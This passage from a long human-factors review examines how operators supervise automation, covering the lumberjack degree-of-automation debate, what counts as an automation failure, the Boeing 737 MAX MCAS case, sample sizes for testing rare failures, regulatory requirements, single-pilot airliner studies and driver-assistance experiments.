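However, Jamieson and Skraaning's summary understates the effects found with professionals. Six of the ten zeros belong to Metzger and Parasuraman, whose abstract reports benefits from the reliable aid and worse detection of a conflict with the imperfect one. It is hard to see how these findings became zero on every measure, and Jamieson and Skraaning took the zeros from the meta-analysis. The summary includes only the routine result from the icing experiment, although the pilots stalled far more often when the aid was wrong. Both experiments tested professionals on something close to their own job, and both found that failures of the aid did harm.

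Evidence from professionals supports the claim that operators do worse when an aid fails than they would have done without it. The lumberjack claim proper is that this harm grows with the degree of automation. For professionals, almost the only support for that comes from the icing experiment.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a direct test of the lumberjack model, which predicts that more automation will lower workload, reduce situation awareness and make failures harder to handle. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator. A computerized system helped them test the plant's pressure relief system, with four degrees of automation, starting from manual. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. The experiment found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on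 how crews dealt with the failure, and situation awareness rose with automation. The rise was large by the usual standards (a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning that the degree of automation accounted for 30 percent of the variation in scores once other factors in the design were set aside).

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Adding the awareness result from their experiment, a tau of 1, to the eleven in the earlier meta-analysis changes the average from −.29 to −.19, which is no longer statistically significant.

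### The reply

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their meta-analysis in the same issue of the journal, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They agreed that the meta-analysis had lacked experiments with real operators in realistic settings and welcomed the attempt to supply one, but they didn't think this experiment could overturn the model.

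Their main objection was that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack claim concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or makes a mistake. An aid that helps operators manage faults and doesn't break down might well improve how they manage them, so finding no harm from more automation is no surprise. This objection seems logically right to me, and nothing in the crews' results refutes it.

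Wickens and colleagues also criticized the awareness measure, which scored whether operators knew how important each plant parameter was at a given moment. They argued that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's state is crucial without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, and a freeze probe would have tested the latter. This criticism weakens the most striking result, but it doesn't explain why scores rose with automation, since the same crews presumably had the same general knowledge at every level.

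The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. This is a limited problem because the model makes a separate prediction about failures, which an experiment can test on its own if the automation is what fails. The 2018 paper classified the experiment's task performance as routine performance, while the 2020 paper treats it as failure performance. This suggests that the two are hard to distinguish when the plant malfunctions but the aid does not.

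Only eight crews did each order of conditions, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The crews' opinions also pointed the other way. Their answers about problems of being "out of the loop", meaning cut off from what the system is doing, fitted the lumberjack model, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because they found no such effect on performance. Opinions are weak evidence of performance, but the awareness score did not measure performance either.

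Wickens and colleagues called the model's application to complex work an open question, and the evidence supports that. The nuclear experiment doesn't refute the model, but it shows that a designer can automate more of a procedure for trained crews without the losses one would expect from the averages in student experiments, at least while the aid keeps working.

### What counts as an automation failure

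If a procedure system can't sense that a valve is stuck, it may go on to the next step. An engineer might say that the valve failed and the automation worked, but the operator relying on the system to run the test would probably say that the automation failed.

Skraaning and Jamieson took up this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had rarely explained what they meant by the term, which left it unclear what sorts of failure can test a model's predictions. They described three aviation events that don't fit a narrow definition and proposed a classification, which van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, summarize as follows:

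- **Elementary failures**, in which a single component of the automation breaks down.
- **Systemic failures**, in which the trouble lies in how pieces of equipment, logic or functions work together.
- **Breakdowns between people and automation.**
- **Human and organizational slips**, such as inadequate training.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the narrow definition is awkward. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall while the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the sensor reading was wrong, and the software did what its designers had specified, repeatedly lowering the nose for 8.5 seconds at a time. The designers had expected pilots to recognize a familiar trim fault and follow the checklist, but the pilots were already busy with the many other alarms that the bad sensor had set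 off. Van Paassen and colleagues concede that a sensor may not, technically, be part of the automation, but they argue that operators are concerned with what the automation does for them.

One proposal is to classify failures by mechanism instead of by visible symptom. A device can break, work as programmed in a situation its designers didn't foresee, or coordinate badly with the operator, and several automated functions can interfere with one another. In a recent 737 MAX incident, a device opened the flight deck door when cabin pressure dropped, as intended, but the door blocked a lavatory door, which the designers had not foreseen.

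Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that any classification scheme can settle what counts as an automation failure, because someone has to decide what belongs to the system and whose expectations it must meet. Labels also affect who is blamed after an accident. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, but neither directs it to an organization that knew about a problem and did nothing. If operators don't understand their automation, the cause may be poor training or an interface that is hard to learn from. Chiou would allow several labels per case and thinks a list of them would be most useful in testing, as a set of known hazards to check for.

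The narrow definition of failure is better for testing the lumberjack model. The model predicts harm because the operator has stopped doing a job and suddenly has to do it again, which happens only if the machine stops doing the job or does it wrongly. If any fault anywhere in the plant counted, a supporter or a critic could explain away almost any result by choosing a different kind of failure. The broad list is more useful for deciding whether a new system is safe, because an evaluator who only switches the aid off will miss failures like that of MCAS.

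Jamieson and Skraaning also objected that real equipment often can't be ranked by degree of automation, a problem that better failure categories would not solve. They cite a report for the FAA on airlines that began with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots and then dropped it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately and in different combinations, so the combinations don't form a single ranking. The meta-analysis avoided this problem because experimenters had designed their conditions so that they could be ranked.

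### Students, former operators and untrained users

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to find out whether novices behave like operators, because if they do, researchers could run much larger experiments. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes the programme, which began in 2012 with a low-cost simulator. In three large experiments, novices carried out common control-room tasks. In a fourth, formerly licensed operators worked through a scenario on an analog full-scope simulator and on a digital simulator of part of the control room. Using both simulators helps to separate the effects of expertise and equipment.

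The NRC regards the fourth experiment as further validating the findings from novices. This validation is useful for identifying which control-room tasks are demanding, but it is much weaker evidence that novices and operators would supervise automation alike, because two people can find a task equally hard and still differ in when they check the automation. Former operators may also have lost some of the habits of current operators.

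Real crews can reach a safe outcome in many ways, which makes their performance hard to compare. The researchers therefore had a former operator on their own team play the senior reactor operator and keep each session on the same path. This gave cleaner data, but it also removed the crew's freedom to improvise, which is part of what a crew would rely on if the automation failed.

A later experiment in the programme varied the degree of automation. Participants acted as reactor operators in a three-person crew following emergency procedures. In one condition the system acted only with the operator's consent, and in the other it acted unless the operator objected. Watkins and colleagues found that the second, more automated condition did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it increased workload and time pressure, particularly on the simpler tasks, perhaps because an operator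 who may object has to keep pace with the system. Responses were faster in some contexts. Physiological measures detected effects that the ratings did not.

These results differ from those of Balfe's signallers, whose workload fell at every step, but the signallers' conditions were much further apart, ranging from setting each route by hand to leaving nearly all routes to the machine. The two nuclear conditions were both intermediate and differed mainly in who had to speak up. Together with the recalculated result from the meta-analysis, the nuclear results make it unsafe to assume that a somewhat more automated system will take less work to supervise.

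Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, ask how far these findings apply to people with no training. Generative AI, such as a chatbot that writes a whole report on request, automates all four stages at once for nearly a billion users in almost any field. They state that researchers had established the lumberjack effect and similar findings "exclusively in trained operators working within bounded domains".

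The first half of that is generous, since students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis and their training usually amounted to practice on the experimental task. Rovira's own command-task experiment is one of the 18. The second half is stronger. Those experiments had a defined task, a way to score it and a moment at which the automation failed, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a lease and later about a rash may have no way to tell which answer was wrong. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the classic effects persist, grow stronger or change under these conditions.

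## Testing for rare failures and adverse conditions

To decide whether to approve a system, a regulator needs to know whether its intended users can operate it safely, including on a night shift with a failed sensor and three alarms sounding. The evaluator chooses the participants, the situations and the definition of success, and a poor choice of any of them can make an unsafe system look safe.

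### Choosing people, situations and pass marks

Participants should have the skills, training and habits of the future users. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, HeraldNet reported a suggestion to include ordinary airline pilots in such tests alongside test pilots. Test pilots know their aircraft unusually well and expect things to go wrong, so an automation failure is less likely to surprise them.

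Students are easier to recruit than operators but can stand in for them only on some tasks. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) limited their nuclear simulator experiments with students to work that follows rules or uses practised skills, such as checking a reading. Students don't know enough about a plant to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, which is often what an operator has to do when automation fails.

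The nuclear industry has unusually detailed instructions for choosing test situations. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually known as NUREG-0711, sets out how NRC staff review a plant's design. The NRC expects the applicant to vary the state of the plant, the tasks and the circumstances that make people perform badly, such as a burst of signals after a long quiet period, night work, noise and poor lighting. Some scenarios must involve failed instruments or the monitoring of an automatic system that matters for safety, and others should provoke errors to see whether the crew recovers. The NRC also warns against relying too much on scenarios that are likely to end well, easy to run or familiar from textbooks.

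Suppose a supplier wants approval for an aid that highlights aircraft on course to pass too close to each other and leaves the controller to move them apart. In every scenario, controllers must act at least two minutes before the aircraft would be closest. The scenarios run in this order.

| Scenario | Circumstances | What the aid does | Extra pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Day shift, 12 aircraft | Works | None |
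| High traffic | 24 aircraft and constant radio calls | Works | Workload ratings no higher than without the aid |
| Night and fatigue | Five aircraft at 3 a.m., late in a shift | Silently misses one conflict | No more misses than the plan allows |
| Bad weather | Aircraft leave their routes to avoid storms | Raises several false alarms | Controllers still act on genuine alerts |
| Degraded sensor | Radar shows an old altitude for one aircraft | Highlights the wrong pair | Controllers confirm the altitude by radio |
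| Several alarms | An emergency begins as a radio channel fails | Shuts down with a warning | Controllers take over within 30 seconds |

An evaluator of driver assistance would use fog or low sun instead of storms, but the logic would be the same.

The silent miss is meant to surprise controllers, so it comes before the other failures. A controller who has seen the aid go wrong may check it more closely afterwards. The laboratory evidence for such a first-failure effect is weak, but guarding against it takes little effort. The miss should come after the aid has worked reliably for several hours, and at a different time for each controller, because colleagues may tell each other when to expect it. A second group should handle the same traffic without the aid. If they also miss the conflict, it was probably too hard to see, and the result is not evidence about the aid.

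The two-minute limit should come from the time aircraft need to turn or climb, and the evaluator should fix it before anyone takes part. Otherwise, a supplier who learns that the slowest controller acted with 95 seconds to spare will find it easy to believe that 90 seconds is enough. The NRC lets applicants submit a plan for review in advance, with detailed scenarios, measures and acceptance criteria. However, an applicant may instead submit only the results and a description of the method, so reviewers cannot object to the criteria beforehand.

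### How many people a surprise failure requires

An evaluator can surprise each controller only once, so each person provides a single result, caught or missed. Suppose that 30 percent of controllers miss the conflict without the aid and 50 percent miss it with the aid. The evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference, in either direction, where none exists. The number of people in each group then has to be

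n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.50 − 0.30)² ≈ 90

In the sample-size calculation, 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false positive and 0.84 to 80 percent power. Detecting a difference that would alarm regulators takes about 180 controllers. A gap between 60 and 20 percent requires only about 20 people per group, but a gap between 10 and 5 percent requires more than 430. Testing the surprise event both by day and at night doubles these numbers, because the same people can't take part twice.

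Real evaluations often have only a handful of crews, and sometimes none of them misses the failure. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that none of eight crews misses is (1 − p)⁸. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

| Crews tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate (95% bound) |
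| --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Requiring all eight crews to catch a failure is a crude test. If 20 percent of crews would miss the failure, the system still passes about one time in six, and if 5 percent would miss it, the system fails about one time in three.

Approval often depends on showing that a new system is no worse than the old one, which is harder than finding a difference. Suppose 20 percent of controllers miss the conflict with or without the aid, and the regulator will tolerate a miss rate up to 10 percentage points higher with it. Ruling out a larger increase takes about 200 people per group, even if the evaluator accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing the aid.

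Repeating the failure ten times with each of eight crews produces 80 results, but the crews soon expect the aid to fail, as the pilots in the icing experiment presumably did. A better method is to record how often controllers check aircraft that the aid has not highlighted, which provides hours of data per person. This can't replace a surprise failure, however, because people can look at a conflict without noticing it.

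Small tests are much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones. If a display flaw causes problems for one user in ten, a test with 15 participants has a 79 percent chance of revealing it. Many regulators in effect use tests to search for design faults.

### What the authorities ask for

The main texts have quite different requirements, and none calls for a sample large enough to show that few operators would miss a surprise failure.

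| Text | Version | What it requires | Number of participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NUREG-0711 (US nuclear plants) | Revision 3, November 2012 | Performance tests of the whole control room, including crew and procedures | Not fixed |
| Section 25.1302 (large aircraft) | In force in Europe since 2007 and in the US since 2013 | Trained crews can do their tasks safely and manage foreseeable errors | Not fixed |
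| Human factors guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (medical devices) | February 2016 | Representative users do critical tasks in realistic conditions | At least 15 per user group |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk AI) | Adopted in 2024 | Human overseers can stay aware of automation bias | No test specified |

The central requirement in the nuclear industry is integrated system validation, which O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) described for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation*. The applicant tests equipment, software, procedures and people together against performance criteria. If the crew fails a criterion, the applicant has to assess the problem and, if necessary, correct the design and check the correction. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves open how often crews would miss a later failure.

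Revision 3 is still current, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) refer reviewers to it in their update of the NRC's companion guidelines on control room design. Advanced reactors have a newer approval rule, Part 53, which includes an explicit human factors requirement, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that the rule would take effect 30 days after its publication, which was scheduled for April 3, 2026.

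In March 2026, the NRC also issued *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), which gives guidance on fitting human factors reviews to particular designs. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, it did so because NUREG-0711 was meant for large conventional reactors and could lead to reviews out of proportion to the lower risk expected from new ones. Scaling the reviews is reasonable if the reactor can stay safe without operator action, but lower risk from the reactor doesn't make its automation easier to supervise.

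The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have closely matching rules for aircraft equipment. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage the kinds of error reasonably expected in service. Manufacturers can show compliance in several ways, from comparison with an approved system to tests with pilots, so the rules do not guarantee that pilots will face a surprise failure in a simulator.

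The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but it is the most specific about participants. Manufacturers should give participants realistic training, wait long enough for them to forget some of it, and examine the cause of each error on a critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. If all 15 nurses in a test succeed, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 percent. In December 2022, the FDA published further draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit.

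Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning in the manual might satisfy this wording, but the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message did so even though they knew they should look for other signs. As adopted, the article applies from August 2, 2026 to a list of high-risk uses and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars and trains, but the EU has to take it into account when it writes new rules for them.

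### The 737 MAX and the missing alarms

Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS, the software that lowered the 737 MAX's nose, activated when it should not have. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains what went wrong with the test.

Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the safety requirements are, and in this case it depended on pilots responding quickly. Boeing made four assumptions:

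- Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the trim.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorized.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

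In the simulator, Boeing moved the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that trims the nose up or down, as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement. In a real aircraft, the same reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Airline crews therefore had to identify the fault amid several alarms that Boeing's pilots did not face in the simulator.

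The false reading occurred on three flights, and the crews responded in three different ways.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, switched off the electric trim, tried it again and switched it off for good | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
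| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Countered two movements and switched off the electric trim, which was apparently on again shortly before the crash | 157 people died |

No crew switched off the trim at its first movement, although Boeing's analysis implied that they would. The Ethiopian crew had trouble four months after the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described this failure and told pilots to leave the trim off. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews in both accidents did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had expected, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

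Investigators studied these three flights because two of them crashed, so the flights can't establish how often crews would have failed. The NTSB accepted that training and experience influence pilots' responses, but it held that a design should limit the consequences of human error. Its position is stronger than the argument that the first crew's success shows the procedure worked and that better training was the answer, because Boeing's safety case depended on nearly every crew responding well.

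A small test would probably have exposed the problem. If one crew in four would have responded too late with all the alarms going off, a test with eight ordinary crews would have had a 90 percent chance of revealing it.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should require Boeing, and then the makers of other large aircraft, to reconsider their assumptions about pilots in light of every alert that a failure could produce, and should tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should develop methods for testing those assumptions and write the methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action, and then require such systems. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

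### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA about letting one pilot of a large airliner rest during cruise while the other flies alone, which could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Rutten and Buch (2023) planned the study's simulator experiments in *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan*, well over a year before the pilots flew them.

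Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In each crew, one pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone while the captain left the simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios:

- **A sick passenger.** On the way to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew called after 10, 20, 30 and 35 minutes. The passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally needed an immediate landing. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the obvious airport.
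- **A double hydraulic failure.** On the way to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated after ten minutes. The other failed as the captain returned.

The pilot could call the captain back at any time, but the captain was then supposed to spend 15 minutes only watching and catching up, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The pilots rated their workload on the raw NASA-TLX and their situation awareness on a questionnaire. The researchers also interviewed the pilots and analysed video recordings. These are the median ratings of mental demand from the pilots who had flown alone, on a scale from 0 to 10.

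| | Until the captain resumed duty | With both pilots on duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Double hydraulic failure | 7.9 | 6.8 |

The medians do not show how widely the pilots' ratings varied. During the first part of the hydraulic failure, two pilots rated the mental demand at 10 and two rated it at 0. The researchers said that the numbers had no statistical relevance and that their aim was to find hazards.

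One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because of another alarm. Another pilot headed for Lisbon without realizing that the airport had closed, and discovered the mistake while briefing the captain. Three crews calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust. This made London, about an hour further away, the nearest usable airport, although the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not find out whether the crews had left out reverse thrust deliberately.

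The captains also broke the 15-minute rule in five of the nine passenger runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs, often by helping with calculations or decisions. Their help probably made the lone pilot's workload look lower than it would be if the captain were too groggy to assist.

During the hydraulic failure, captains who had just returned rated their situation awareness higher than the pilots who had been there throughout (median 46.9 against 32.8). Several captains said the A350's displays make it easy to catch up, which may explain the difference. But a person who has missed a quarter of an hour may not know what they missed, and a freeze probe could have checked their knowledge directly.

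The study's most important limitation is that no crew flew the same scenarios with two pilots on duty throughout, so it can't show how many of the errors resulted from flying alone. The captains also had not slept, and everyone knew that something would cut the rest short.

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, simulated an engine fire after in-flight rest in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. and began the flight at 6 a.m. The first officer slept in the cockpit, wearing electrodes that recorded sleep, while the captain flew alone. The researchers did not tell the pilots that the rest might end early. For three crews, news of an airport closure ended the rest after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed a rest of two and a half hours, and the fire started 40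 minutes after the rest ended.

The crews whose rest had ended early took about as long as the other crews to press the fire button (1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9) and to release the second extinguisher (2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8). They took longer to clear the warning (6.1 minutes, compared with 2.3), mostly because of one crew, but this step was not urgent. One of the three first officers woken early did not feel fit to act, so the captain dealt with the fire alone.

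The captains' results illustrate underload well. After 90 minutes alone, both captains in the longer condition rated their workload 1 out of 5, the lowest possible rating, and their boredom 6 out of 7. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. The researchers planned to have ten crews fly both conditions, but recruitment fell short, so they did no significance tests. The similar response times are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless, especially since none of the first officers woke from deep sleep.

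Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety, mainly for reasons from outside the two experiments. Existing sensors are worse than a colleague at detecting pilot incapacitation, and no one had found a full replacement for two pilots checking each other's work. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, more than twice the recovery time in the A350 scenarios. A pilot alone at the controls also can't leave to use the toilet.

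This conclusion is about the evidence; the researchers did not show that single-pilot flight is dangerous. All nine pilots in the A350 switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, but with only nine tested, the failure rate could still be as high as 28 percent. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the new systems that would support a lone pilot, so the conclusion applies to today's cockpits. EASA accepted the conclusion and decided to focus its rulemaking on using new cockpit technology with two pilots. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025), the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further.

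### Months without a failure

Evaluations like these can simulate a rare failure, but not the long period of uneventful use before it, when complacency is most likely to develop. Suppose the controller's aid in the earlier example silently misses a conflict once in 10,000 working hours. A controller who works 1,500 hours a year will meet such a miss about once in seven years. By then the controller may have stopped comparing altitudes, lost some skill at doing so, and learned from colleagues that nobody else does it either.

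Simulators also remove many of the reasons not to act. Some of the A350 pilots said that on a real flight they would probably have waited longer before calling the captain. Waking the captain for a passenger who turns out to be fine is embarrassing, and it might force the aircraft to land early if the schedule depends on the rest period. After a year of quiet flights, a first officer may be even more reluctant to call.

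Evaluators could study some of this after approval. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, so an airline could include an unannounced automation failure in a routine session and compare pilots new to a system with pilots who have used it for a year. The pilots would still know they were in a simulator, where failures are common, so the test would probably underestimate complacency. The results would also come too late for the original decision, unless approval were provisional.

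EASA's plan to gather experience with new cockpit technology in two-pilot flights has a similar gap. Those flights should show whether the equipment works and how often it fails, but they don't reproduce the situation of a pilot who has flown alone for a hundred uneventful nights.

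## Driving and rail: simulators, test tracks and real operation

Drivers already use automation every day, and researchers have recorded them with in-car cameras for weeks or months, whereas no evaluator can make a pilot fly a hundred uneventful nights just to study the pilot's attention. Researchers have also studied the same questions in driving simulators and on test tracks, so driving is the best field for seeing how much the results depend on the setting.

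Most of the evidence concerns systems that both steer and control speed. The Society of Automotive Engineers ranks driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). With partial automation (level 2), such as BlueCruise, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. With conditional automation (level 3), the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. According to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first fully certified level 3 system in 2022, initially only on parts of the German highway network and at up to 60 km/h. Adaptive cruise control ranks below both levels because it keeps a distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver.

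A driver who reads a message under partial automation is checking less than the rules require and may be complacent, but under conditional automation the same behavior is an intended use of the car.

### What drivers do in simulators

In 1999, de Waard and colleagues put 20 people in a simulated car on an automated highway. When another car merged only 0.1 metres ahead, the automation failed to respond, and ten of the 20 never pressed the brake (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*). With so small a sample, the true share of drivers who would not brake could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

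The drivers' average heart rate fell from 73.4 beats a minute before the merge to 71.9 during it, so the event does not seem to have alarmed them much. They may have trusted the automation to handle the merge, which would be complacency, or they may have remembered that they were in a simulator and couldn't be hurt. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Failure rates in simulators also depend heavily on how much time drivers have to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports an experiment in which all 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane after partial automation reached its limit in a bend. They first had to get their hands back on the wheel, and their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. De Winter and colleagues cite another simulator study in which drivers who had not been watching the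 road avoided a stationary object after a warning five or seven seconds before they reached it. Neither result is an estimate of how often drivers fail in traffic.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2022) tested whether supervising a car brings on the vigilance decrement. They had 26 people, averaging 19 years old, drive a simulator for 40 minutes, either by hand or with partial automation, and press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw a hazard. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups did about equally well overall, but that performance deteriorated more with automation. As the drive went on, drivers with automation raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

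False alarms rose, so growing caution can't explain the decline, as it can in many older vigilance experiments. The drivers seem to have lost sensitivity. The two groups' overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ, so an evaluator who relied on the questionnaire would have missed the problem. But the groups were small, the drivers were young, and they responded by pressing a button rather than braking.

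Lee and colleagues measured braking and steering. Their 48 participants, all regular drivers, sat in a real car body inside a moving dome at the University of Leeds. Each drove four times along an urban road at 30 miles an hour, twice manually and twice with partial automation that let them keep their hands off the wheel. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car approached, and half of these encounters became hazardous. The experimenters told the drivers that the automation could not detect hazards.

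| Hazard | First response when driving by hand | First response with automation | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 13 metres a second. Eye tracking showed that drivers using automation looked at the hazards as early as when they drove by hand, and earlier in one type of encounter. The delay came between seeing the hazard and acting on it. Part of it may be an artefact, because any turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees counted as a response, and people who steer by hand constantly make small corrections. Drivers supervising automation also have some reason to wait, since they must take over and then switch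 the system back on, but these drivers knew that the car would not stop for a pedestrian.

Halin and colleagues tested whether people still use automation when driving gets difficult. Their 29 participants drove a simulated route through a small town and around a highway six times and could switch adaptive cruise control on or off as they liked. Traffic ranged from light to heavy with roadworks, and on half of the drives a voice asked them to add two-digit numbers. When they had no sums to do, participants used cruise control 52 percent of the time in light traffic and 43 percent in the most complex conditions. Doing sums did not significantly change how much they used it.

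In the laboratory experiments on trust, people turned to automation more when they were busy, but these drivers turned to it less when the road became complicated. This may be because cruise control is little help to someone who has to keep braking. They also had reason to avoid it because the simulator's brake pedal neither slowed the car nor switched off cruise control while it was on. They had to turn it off with a button before they could brake. Drivers steered more steadily with cruise control, but they used it mainly on the highway, where steering steadily is easier.

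### Hitting an object in plain view

On a test track, participants drive a real car and feel real deceleration, away from other traffic. In an influential experiment on driver attention by Volvo researchers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

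Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them what the system could not do and that the driver was responsible. Neither measure prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had wrongly expected the car to handle the object. The drivers saw it but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because the car had handled everything for half an hour.

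The drivers on the track had the information to know what was happening but apparently misjudged what would happen next. This differs from inattention, since a driver looking at a phone has little situation awareness of any kind. They may not have been complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, because they were checking as often as anyone could ask. A gaze-monitoring camera would have rated them attentive. They had evidently learned from the explanation they received that the system had limits, but not how to recognize one when it appeared.

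Some drivers may instead have looked at the object without taking it in, as operators did in earlier experiments with gauges and radar. The 28 percent also combines the car with the garbage bag, which some people might choose to drive over. Still, the result probably reflects expectation to a large extent, since it also fits the Leeds experiment, in which drivers with automation saw the hazards in time but responded late.

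Drivers become inattentive when nothing keeps them engaged. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2005 Japanese test-track experiment in which 30 people rode in a highly automated car after being told that its steering might fail. Eight of them fell asleep. When the steering wheel suddenly turned by itself while the car was travelling at 10 to 15 km/h, the median response time was about a second, but some drivers took more than five, especially after an hour of driving. In an American track study, 6 of 12 drivers sent texts or emails and 10 reached into a rear compartment while the car drove itself. Only one or two did so with cruise control alone, though that drive was shorter.

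The Volvo experiment removed much of this inattention, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Evaluators therefore have to test both whether drivers pay attention and whether attentive drivers avoid a crash. Recording only where drivers look tests only the first.

### Brain and heart recordings on the road

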